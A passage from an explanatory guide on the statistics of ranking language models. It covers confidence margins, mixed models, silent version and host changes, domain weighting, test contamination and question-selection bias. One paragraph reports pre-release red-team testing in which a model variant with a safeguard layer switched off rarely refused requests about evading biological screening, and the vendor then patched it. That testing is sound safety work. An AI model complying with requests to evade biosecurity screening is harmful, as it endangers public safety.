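The intervals also depend on what the tester treats as one observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompts per question. Treating all 570,000 results per model as independent separated the models clearly. When each subject's average was one observation, many rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis applies only to these questions and prompts, while the second allows for new subjects.

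With so many observations, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an *indifference margin* in advance, such as two points, and testing whether one model leads by more than that. In the 200-item example, A's lead of five points is significantly greater than zero but not significantly greater than two, because the interval starts at 0.9. A buyer who would switch only for a lead of more than two points doesn't yet have enough evidence to switch.

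### What mixed models add

The methods so far work with averages and differences. A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) instead describes the chance of each correct answer. ("Model" here means a set of equations, not a chat model.) A simple version is:

```
log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the chat model + easiness of the item
```

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A chat model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on an item with an easiness of −1 and a 95% chance on an item with an easiness of +1. For a model with an ability of 1.5, the chances are 62% and 92%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 11 percentage points on the hard item and 3 on the easy one, which helps explain why gaps narrow when a test is too easy.

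The software estimates each model's ability and each item's easiness together from all the results, treating the items as draws from a larger population. Keller and colleagues applied a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to results from 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

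It also shows where the variation comes from. The chat models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their answers varied less between trials, but their success varied more between questions. Extra trials would therefore help more on the logic set, and extra questions more on the table set, according to the variance formulas at the start of this section. The estimates of difficulty can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA Diamond, they had little to do with the difficulty the question writers had assigned, so either people and chat models find different questions hard or the labels are wrong.

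The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that an item is harder or easier for every chat model to the same degree. If one vendor's models do poorly on a certain type of puzzle and another's don't, the equation is wrong unless the analyst adds a term for that difference. Analysts also usually assume that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which may not fit a test with many trivial questions and a few nearly impossible ones. NIST notes that analysts can use the data to run some checks on these assumptions.

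*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, extends the approach to results with several levels, such as repeated trials within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. It is Bayesian, so the analyst also specifies which values are plausible before seeing the data. Estimates for groups with few results also draw on data from the other groups, which moves them towards the overall average. This is useful when a single trial costs hundreds of dollars and the test has to be small, but the starting assumptions then affect the estimates more.

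One of the institute's demonstrations used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. A given model either always or never solved many of these tasks, and equations that allowed more variation in success rates between tasks fitted the results better. However, when the institute compared two chat models across several subdomains, HiBayES gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, with more detail about their uncertainty. A paired test is therefore usually enough to compare two models on one set of independent items.

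UK AISI also states that HiBayES can compare many models without statistical adjustments. Moving extreme estimates towards the average reduces false alarms only if the analyst treats the chat models' abilities, not just the items, as draws from a common population. If the analyst estimates each ability separately, the problem of 153 comparisons remains.

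## Why does the order change with the model version or the host?

A confidence interval allows for luck in the questions and answers, but it assumes that a repeat of the test would use the same model, which often isn't true. Vendors replace the version behind a model's name, and two companies can run the same model differently. One new version of Claude scored 24 percentage points higher than the previous one on Humanity's First Exam, and a fault at one host lowered an OpenAI model's score on a mathematics test by 13 points.

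### What a model name refers to

A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as `gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17`. An *alias* is a general name that the vendor can later point to a different version. A tester who uses an alias in March and again in June may be testing two different versions without knowing it.

Vendors also retire snapshots. Requests for a retired version may fail, or the vendor may reroute them to a newer model. A tester will notice a failed request but may miss a rerouted one, because it still returns a normal answer.

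In June and July 2026, Kelly and colleagues used seven models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose variants of the questions for Humanity's First Exam. Before they began the final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and rerouted requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 out of the results. If they had missed the change, the table would have listed 3.6 twice, once under the name 3.5, and readers might have concluded that 3.6 was no better than 3.5.

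Testers can't always choose a model name that includes a date. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five of the six names had no date. An undated name may still refer to one fixed version, but testers can't tell from the name alone. The replies identified the models only by those same names, and OpenAI's replies also lacked a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server setup behind an answer.

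Ezaki and colleagues therefore limit their findings to the versions they used and the period when they collected data. One of their six models was Gemini 3.5 Flash, so anyone who repeats that part of the study after the rerouting will test a different model under the old name.

### How far one release can move a model

Humanity's First Exam includes two successive versions of Claude Fable, both at maximum effort. Apart from the ranks and pass@1, the figures here are for family pass^4, the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16:

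| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank out of 18 | 14 | 9 | |
| pass@1 | 85.7% | 93.4% | +7.7 |
| Family pass^4 | 49.7% | 73.7% | +24.0 |
| The same, with missing answers counted as correct | 54.7% | 76.9% | +22.2 |
| Mathematics and rule-following | 70.8% | 83.3% | +12.5 |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | +1.8 |
| Spatial relationships and positions | 33.4% | 74.3% | +40.9 |
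| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | +31.9 |

Fable 5.1 scored below Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (56.8%), and Fable 5.2 scored well above it. Fewer refusals explain little of the improvement, since the gain is almost as large when missing answers count as correct. About five-sixths of the gain comes from the spatial and vision questions. A tester who used only text puzzles like the seating puzzle might have seen a much smaller change. The two versions' confidence intervals overlap on the two categories closest to such puzzles.

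The 5.2 release moved Fable up five places but had less effect on Anthropic's best score. Without it, Anthropic's top model would have been Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 67.6%, and the company would still have ranked last of the three vendors.

The order of the vendors can change between generations, though. Kelly and colleagues also tested eleven older models for reference. These are the best family pass^4 scores from each generation, at the highest effort tested:

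| Vendor | Best older model | Best current model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 54.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 92.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 47.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 73.7% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43.6% | Gemini 4 Neon, 85.8% |

Anthropic is just ahead of Google among the older models but 12 points behind among the current ones. Its lead among the older models is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The exam was also harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the other two older models, because the team used its failures, along with those of other earlier models, to pick the questions.

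Scores differ much more between generations than between vendors. GPT-5.6 Sol led the older models but would place 14th among the current 18. A journalist who tested it against Gemini 4 Neon would find Google more than 30 points ahead of OpenAI, mostly because Google's model is newer. The result would be accurate for those two versions but badly misleading about the companies.

### Newer is not always better

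At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on family pass^4 than GPT-6 Astra, the model it followed:

| Questions | Families | GPT-6 Astra, low | GPT-6.2 Astra, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 136 | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| Mathematics and rule-following | 40 | 91.7% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| Spatial relationships and positions | 27 | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Vision | 51 | 75.4% | 83.7% |

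The overall difference could be chance, since the intervals overlap. The 34-point drop in mathematics and rule-following is almost certainly not chance, because with 40 families the margins of error are at most about 9 points for the older model and 15 for the newer one, too small to explain it.

A likely reason is that the newer model reasons less at low effort. It averaged 14 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 65 for GPT-6 Astra. At the highest effort tested, the newer model leads on these questions, 98.3% to 92.5%. So a company that upgrades and leaves the effort at "low" could get much worse results on tasks like this exam's mathematics questions.

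Sometimes a new version makes no measurable difference. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6% and the older GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28.6%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models" on biology benchmarks.

Progress is even harder to see on tasks that call for judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. In each of the test's 92 pairs, a researcher who felt confident about both proposals had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with this answer key an estimated 77% of the time, so the key is much less certain than the one for the seating puzzle.

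The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 came first. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance.

Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score as high as Fable 5 is more than one in three. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, so they carry less information than 92 independent pairs would. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and Baig and colleagues saw a similar rise when the model scored the proposals one at a time.

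### Changes under an unchanged name

The best-known claim that a model got worse after its release comes from a 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

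Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In the programming test, the June version had started putting code fences around its programs, and the scoring counted the fences as errors. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, though, which mattered to anyone whose software depended on it.

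More recently, Suzuki found that labels can change even when the model name doesn't. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but between the two days it changed the label on one prompt through one of Google's two routes and on two prompts through the other.

Ordinary randomness is an unlikely explanation. Even if the model had been choosing between two labels by tossing a coin, the chance of it giving one label all five times on the first day and the other label all five times on the second would be only 1 in 512. The text of the replies also suggests a cause other than randomness. Two replies to the same prompt differed 1–9% of the time within a day, depending on the route, and 18–52% of the time across days.

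Something therefore probably changed overnight, but Suzuki's data can't show what. New weights, new server software and different hardware could all look the same to a customer. One or two changed labels would move a score on a 70-item test by at most three percentage points, enough to reverse a close comparison. A tester who ran all five trials on the first day would have seen no labels change.

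A vendor can also change the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested several variants that shared the same weights but had different safeguards. One early variant, with a layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. These were test variants, but a similar change to a released model could affect an ordinary reasoning test if the new safeguards also blocked harmless questions.

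Published scores can change even when the model probably hasn't. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Over about two hours, the hallucination rate listed for Astra fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate listed for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Anyone copying a vendor's figures into a comparison should note when they read them, and preferably save the page.

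### The same weights on different hosts

Many companies offer the same open-weight models, and customers might expect them all to give similar results. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through a series of hosts on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. It requested high reasoning effort and ran the test 32 times per host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports these median scores, before and after some of the hosts made repairs:

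| Host | First results | Results on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

A Microsoft engineer said Azure scored low because it was using an old version of vLLM, a program for running language models, that ignored the reasoning effort set in each request. Every request ran at medium effort although the testers had asked for high. After Microsoft fixed the problem, Azure's score rose by 13 points, or four of the 30 problems.

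A tester who compared gpt-oss-120b on Azure with another vendor's model before the repair would have attributed Azure's mistake to gpt-oss-120b. The same test a few days later could have produced a different winner, even with the same model name, prompt and host.

CompactifAI, which scored 36.7%, sells compressed versions of open models, and Willison suggests that compression helps explain the low score. Compression changes a model's weights to make it smaller and cheaper to run, so the result is better understood as the score of a different model. Without CompactifAI, the first results range from 80.0% to 93.3%. The range was the same on 20 August, because Amazon's score had fallen to 80.0% and Azure's had risen.

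Closed models have fewer hosts, but the route can still matter. Suzuki sent identical requests to the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's own API and through Amazon's Bedrock service, starting on the same day. These are the numbers of prompts, out of 70, on which the five replies differed that day:

| What changed | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
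| The passages cited as evidence | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Anything in the reply | 31 | 2 | below 0.000001 |

The difference in labels could easily be luck, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The differences in the evidence and the full text are far too large to be luck. They show that the answers were steadier on Bedrock, but they don't show that the answers were more accurate there.

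The study detected no difference between the routes for the other six models. But for the newer Claude models and both OpenAI models, the text varied on all 70 prompts through both routes, so the most sensitive of the three measures could not have shown a difference.

### When a ranking needs a retest

A ranking should list the exact model name, the API or host used, and the test dates beside each score. For example, "GPT-6.2 Astra, high effort, OpenAI API, 1–3 December 2026" is much more useful than "OpenAI". The log should also include the model name and any fingerprint the interface returns, although neither rules out a hidden change.

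To detect such changes, the tester can keep a fixed reference set of items and rerun it at intervals with the same prompt, settings and scoring code. Suppose it contains 50 seating puzzles, with four trials of each on both dates. Because the puzzles are the same, luck in choosing them doesn't affect the comparison. If the within-item variance is 0.04 on both dates, the standard error of the change in accuracy is:

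```
√(2 × 0.04 / (4 × 50)) = 2 points
```

A change of more than about four points is then unlikely to be luck. The set should include some puzzles that the model sometimes gets wrong, since a model that already solves everything can't show an improvement. Refusals, reply lengths and reasoning tokens are also worth comparing. A fault like Azure's might show up as a sudden drop in reasoning tokens, even on puzzles easy enough to solve at medium effort.

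A smaller set of items may sometimes be enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used results from 192 models to estimate the properties of each test item, much as the mixed models in the previous section estimate how easy each item is. They report that this approach can detect a changed model behind an API. They also found that about ten items, chosen to suit each model, could replace several full benchmarks. Their tests measured safe behaviour, so a tester would need to check whether sets this small work for reasoning tasks.

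A reference score may change because of the tester's own code. This is the most likely explanation if every vendor's score drops on the same day. An open model on the tester's own server is a good control. Suzuki ran one, and all 700 of its replies over the two days were identical, so any change in them would have pointed to the test setup.

The tester should also give the ranking an expiry date, after which it needs a retest. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so even a three-month limit would have been too long for a table meant to show its latest flagship. The tester should retest sooner if a model is released or retired, or if results on the reference set clearly change. If the old version is still available, the tester should run it alongside the new one, as Kelly and colleagues did with Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Otherwise, a change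 in the harness since the last test could look like progress by the vendor.

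## Why does the order change with the domain and the choice of questions?

GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's First Exam, but on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. The two tests involve very different work. Even within a single test, the order can depend on how many questions come from each subject and how they were chosen.

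### One pair of models, two winners

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had done for pay. The model gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, such as a ring design, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. People compare the result with the freelancer's version, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good.

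| | Humanity's First Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 544 elementary questions | 240 projects from 23 fields |
| Typical time for a person | 1 to 2 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Tools | None | A computer with over 30 professional programs |
| Who marks | A Gemini model, against a key | People, against a professional's work |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 41.3% |

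The exam scores in the table are family pass^4, the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The number of projects, the fields and the working time come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Google ran the exam, and neither of these two models is Google's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for the winning model, reports the index scores. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to be luck, at nearly five standard errors if both models attempted all 240 projects. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the exam is less certain, at about two standard errors, and it shrinks from 9.7 points to 6.5 if Fable 5.2's refusals and cut-off replies count as correct.

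The index also compares models together with their tools and spending limits. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a mid-2026 round of tests in which Anthropic's models worked in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. These limits were meant to let most projects finish, so the tests came closer to comparing the models at full strength than at equal cost. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

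The choice of judge affects how far apart the models look. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%. Human judges had ranked the two in the same order, but the automated judge's scores were more than twice as high as theirs, and the gap was 0.9 points instead of 2.1. GPT-5.5 had submitted a bathroom picture made by an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and current AI judges are poor at operating such programs.

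Fable does not lead on all other tests of professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, at 65%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge rates finished work. Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on the combined index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but it came ninth on Humanity's First Exam.

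### Five chatbots and 500 calculations

A test that covers several subjects can have a different winner in each. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025. One was to find the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are little help in choosing a vendor today, but they show how subject rankings can mislead.

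The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the four smallest domains, the brackets give 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published scores.

| Domain (prompts) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and conversions (147) | 66.7 | 83.0 | 59.9 | 76.9 | 74.1 |
| Physics (128) | 34.4 | 43.0 | 26.6 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
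| Health and sport (67) | 44.8 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Biology and chemistry (57) | 40.4 (29–53) | 50.9 (38–63) | 40.4 (29–53) | 61.4 (48–73) | 10.5 (5–21) |
| Finance and economics (43) | 44.2 (30–59) | 76.7 (62–87) | 41.9 (28–57) | 76.7 (62–87) | 48.8 (35–63) |
| Statistics and probability (31) | 61.3 (44–76) | 80.6 (64–91) | 64.5 (47–79) | 71.0 (53–84) | 64.5 (47–79) |
| Engineering and construction (27) | 51.9 (34–69) | 74.1 (55–87) | 33.3 (19–52) | 66.7 (48–81) | 44.4 (28–63) |
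| All (500) | 49.4 | 63.0 | 45.2 | 62.8 | 52.0 |

Gemini beat Grok by one question overall, 315 to 314. In the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot is the best at simple math?*, Yanatma counted three domains in which Gemini ranked first, three in which Grok did, and a tie in finance. Several of these leads are tiny, so they may not reflect different strengths. Grok won physics by one question, and Gemini won engineering by two and statistics by three. In finance, both were clearly ahead of ChatGPT-5 and Claude, whose intervals don't overlap with theirs.

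The design adds further uncertainty. Each chatbot gave only one scored answer per prompt, so the results can't show how often a second attempt would have changed the answer. The testers used chat interfaces, which limited their control, and they accessed Gemini through Google AI Studio, a website for developers, rather than the ordinary Gemini app.

An answer also had to match the key exactly after rounding. For a question about body mass index, Gemini calculated 31.874 but gave 31.8. The key was 31.9, so it got no mark. Herambourg and colleagues attribute 29.2% of Gemini's errors and 39.2% of Grok's to rounding or precision, which is 54 and 73 answers. If all of these had counted as correct, Grok would have won by 18 questions. Scoring that leniently would be too generous for a bank balance but reasonable for a rough estimate.

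DeepSeek's 10.5% in biology and chemistry may be a mistake. For the other four chatbots, the domain scores add up exactly to the overall score. DeepSeek's add up to 240 correct answers, or 48.0%, but its published overall score of 52.0% requires 260. The published breakdown of its errors fits 240 wrong answers but not 260, so the overall score is probably right and the domain table is probably missing 20 correct answers. If all 20 belong in biology and chemistry, DeepSeek got 26 of 57 right there, or 45.6%, and beat ChatGPT-5 and Claude. The paper's discussion also says that DeepSeek failed almost completely in health and sport, but the table gives it 47.8% there.

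### Testing whether the order depends on the domain

Different winners in different domains are weak evidence that the models have different strengths, because small samples produce them even when one model is slightly better at everything. The right test looks for an *interaction*, which means that a model's advantage over its rivals changes from one domain to another. In a mixed model of the kind that estimates abilities and item difficulties together, it is one extra term:

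```
log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the chat model
                             + easiness of the domain
                             + easiness of the item
                             + adjustment for this chat model in this domain
```

Without the last line of the equation, some domains are harder than others, but the order of the models is the same in all of them. The analyst fits the equation with and without that line and checks whether adding the line improves the fit by more than chance would.

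ORCA's results don't establish that Gemini was better at maths and Grok at biology and chemistry. Gemini led Grok by 6 points in maths and trailed by 11 in biology and chemistry, a change of 17 points. But these are the two most contrasting of the larger domains, and picking them after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. A fairer check uses the gap between the models in all seven domains. If the two models' results had a correlation of about 0.5, which is within the range reported for Gemini, chance alone would make the gap vary at least as much as it did about 12% of the time.

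The comparison between DeepSeek and ChatGPT-5 appears to give much stronger evidence that the order changes with the domain, but this depends on where 20 missing answers belong. Without them, DeepSeek led by 7 points in maths and trailed by 30 in biology and chemistry, a change of about four standard errors. If they belong in biology, DeepSeek led in both domains and the interaction between model and domain disappears.

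Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues fitted both versions of the equation to their repeated runs of eight models. Their test, AI4Math, has 14 to 16 problems from each of seven branches of mathematics. The branches differed greatly in difficulty, with an estimated average accuracy of 89% in algebra, 80% in logic, 64% in number theory, 30% in probability and 29% in geometry.

They chose between the equations with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes each extra term. A lower BIC is better. The equation without the interaction scored 163.3 lower, and they conclude that the order of the models is stable across the branches.

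The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the BIC difference of 163.3 makes it look. Eight models and seven branches require 42 interaction terms, and with 10,080 answers, the BIC adds a penalty of about 9.2 for each, or 387 in all. The model with the interaction scored only 163 worse, so the interaction must have improved the fit by about 224. An ordinary significance test with 42 extra terms requires an improvement of only 58, so by that test the order does depend on the branch.

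That test is also flawed, because the equation accounts for hard problems but not for problems that are hard for one model in particular. Each model attempted each problem 12 times, and a model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again. By the design-effect formula for related items, a correlation of about 0.26 between a model's answers to the same problem would be enough to reduce the improvement to 58. A correlation that high is plausible, since most of these models usually repeated their results. With about 15 problems per branch, AI4Math is too small to settle the question.

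The paper also finds that Grok-4 has higher odds of success than every other model in all seven branches. Its equation has no interaction between model and branch, so it has to put the models in the same order in every branch, and the seven results aren't separate findings. On individual problems the order can differ. OpenAI's o3-mini did better than Grok-4 on eight problems that involve visualising shapes.

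Branches of mathematics also have a lot in common, so large reversals between them would be surprising. Humanity's First Exam has a sharper divide, with 57 families of text questions and 79 that include images. Kelly and colleagues report how far each model's family pass^4 drops from text to images. The drop is 45.5 points for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 11.5 for GPT-6.1 Terra, which works out at:

| Model | Text only | With images |
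|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 83% | 72% |

Hydrogen leads Terra by 12 points on text and trails it by 22 on images. This 34-point change is about 3.6 standard errors, which is still significant after correcting for all 153 pairs of models. Terra ranks two places higher in the full table, but on this evidence Hydrogen is the better choice for a company that only processes text.

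### Who wins depends on the weights

An overall score is a weighted average of the domain scores. If a test has 60 seating puzzles and 20 sums, the puzzles count three times as much, whether or not anyone meant them to. A's overall lead over B is:

```
overall lead = weight of domain 1 × lead in domain 1 + weight of domain 2 × lead in domain 2 + …
```

Here are invented scores for two models in three domains:

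| Domain | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating puzzles | 95% | 85% | +10 |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 84% | −4 |
| Timetables | 70% | 82% | −12 |

The same scores give different winners under different weights:

| Weights (seating, arithmetic, timetables) | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20%, as in the test | 87.0% | 84.2% | A |
| One third each | 81.7% | 83.7% | B |
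| 20%, 30%, 50%, as in one company's work | 78.0% | 83.2% | B |

All three averages are correct. The first describes this collection of questions, and the third is the most useful to the company. Weighting subjects equally still depends on how the tester divides them. For example, splitting seating puzzles into "rows" and "round tables" would raise their combined weight from a third to a half.

ORCA's ranking also depends on how much each domain counts. Maths and conversions account for 147 of the 500 prompts. Without them, Grok leads Gemini by eight questions instead of trailing by one. If all seven domains count equally, Gemini stays ahead of Grok, 64.9% to 64.5%, but ChatGPT-5 overtakes DeepSeek for third place, 49.1% to 45.9%. That change depends on a doubtful biology score, and if the score is 45.6% instead, DeepSeek stays third.

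Changing how much each domain counts cannot reverse the order of two models if one leads in every domain. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in all four categories that Kelly and colleagues report, by 5.6 to 11.5 points. Reweighting those categories cannot put Fable 5.2 ahead, so its win on the Remote Labor Index must come from something else, such as using software or finishing a long project.

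Some authors choose domains to fit a particular purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise tests that select fields by their share of the economy. Their test covers 11 areas where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering, so a software company that relied on the overall ranking could pick the wrong model. The domain results are also uncertain, because 206 tasks across 11 areas average only 19 per area. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 11 points.

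### How the questions can favour one vendor

Even within a domain, a tester could reverse many rankings by choosing different questions. On ORCA, Gemini beat ChatGPT-5 by 68 questions. The reported correlation between their results (0.38) implies that Gemini solved about 113 prompts that ChatGPT-5 missed, while ChatGPT-5 solved about 45 that Gemini missed. A test with more prompts like those 45 would favour ChatGPT-5, and a similar shift could happen without the tester intending it.

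Leaked questions can change the order, because a model's training text may include a published test and its answers. Suppose model A solves 80% of new seating puzzles and model B solves 82%, but A has memorized the answers to 10 of the test's 50 puzzles from its training text. A then gets all 10 of those and 32 of the other 40, so it scores 84% and ranks above B, the better model. If both models had memorized the same answers, the leak would raise both scores and shrink the gap between them.

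A vendor may not know how much of a test was in its model's training data. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to those flaws might have affected the results, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. New questions are the most direct remedy, but only until they are included in training data.

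*Selection by failure* is a less obvious problem. Testers often drop questions that current models find too easy. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 candidate puzzles, and 20 of these are the same. The models are equally good, but the test can make them look very different:

| Puzzles kept | Number | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those that A failed | 100 | 0% | 80% |
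| Those that A or B failed | 180 | 44% | 44% |

Choosing questions based on both models' failures makes the test harder without favoring either model, while choosing them based on model A's failures alone puts A last. A tester who writes puzzles while chatting with Claude and saves the ones it gets wrong is choosing questions based on Claude's failures alone.

Humanity's First Exam falls between the two. An original question could enter the exam only if at least one of five models failed it: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. For the variants, the team added another model from Google and another from Anthropic, so OpenAI had one of the seven. A weakness found only in OpenAI's models was therefore less likely to get a question into the exam, which may have helped OpenAI's newer models if they share the older models' strengths.

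The effect is probably limited. Sixteen of the 18 ranked models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, and models from different vendors often fail the same ones. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest of the four questions accounted for 61% of the failed trials on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. A tester can measure this effect by recording which model failed each question, then scoring each group of questions separately.

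*Authors with an interest* in the results can influence the questions without cheating. ORCA's answer key comes from Omni Calculator, an online calculator company, and four of ORCA's seven authors list the company's research team as their affiliation. One prompt asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The key divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52, which gives 57 pounds. DeepSeek's answer of 26 pounds was based on the assumption that a puppy of that age has reached about a quarter of its adult weight, and it got no credit. Both methods are rules of thumb, so the question partly tests whether a model uses the same one as Omni.

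Omni has an interest in chatbots doing badly at calculation but no apparent reason to prefer Gemini to Claude, so its position is a better reason to doubt the low scores than to doubt the order. When the author is a vendor, the order could also be biased. For example, most of the image questions in Humanity's First Exam use pictures that Google's own Gemini made, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still did best on them.

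### Change only the numbers

A model can also do well on a question because of details that shouldn't matter. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle called Alice in Wonderland. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

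The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered four variants of a problem sixty times each. The variants differed only in their numbers, all of them 7 or less. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one variant and almost never on another. The pattern was the same whether the prompt asked for careful thought, only specified the format of the answer, or allowed nothing but a number.

To check whether the puzzle had exposed a simple weakness, such as trouble reading the numbers, the researchers kept its first sentence and changed the question. Three control puzzles asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models solved every version of these controls, so they could read the sentence, follow the family relationships and add the numbers. They failed at combining these steps, and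 only for some numbers.

The study came out in January 2026 but tested older models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which were released between 2023 and early 2025. Its results therefore don't show that current models would fail this puzzle. The reasoning models did better than the others but still varied sharply between versions.

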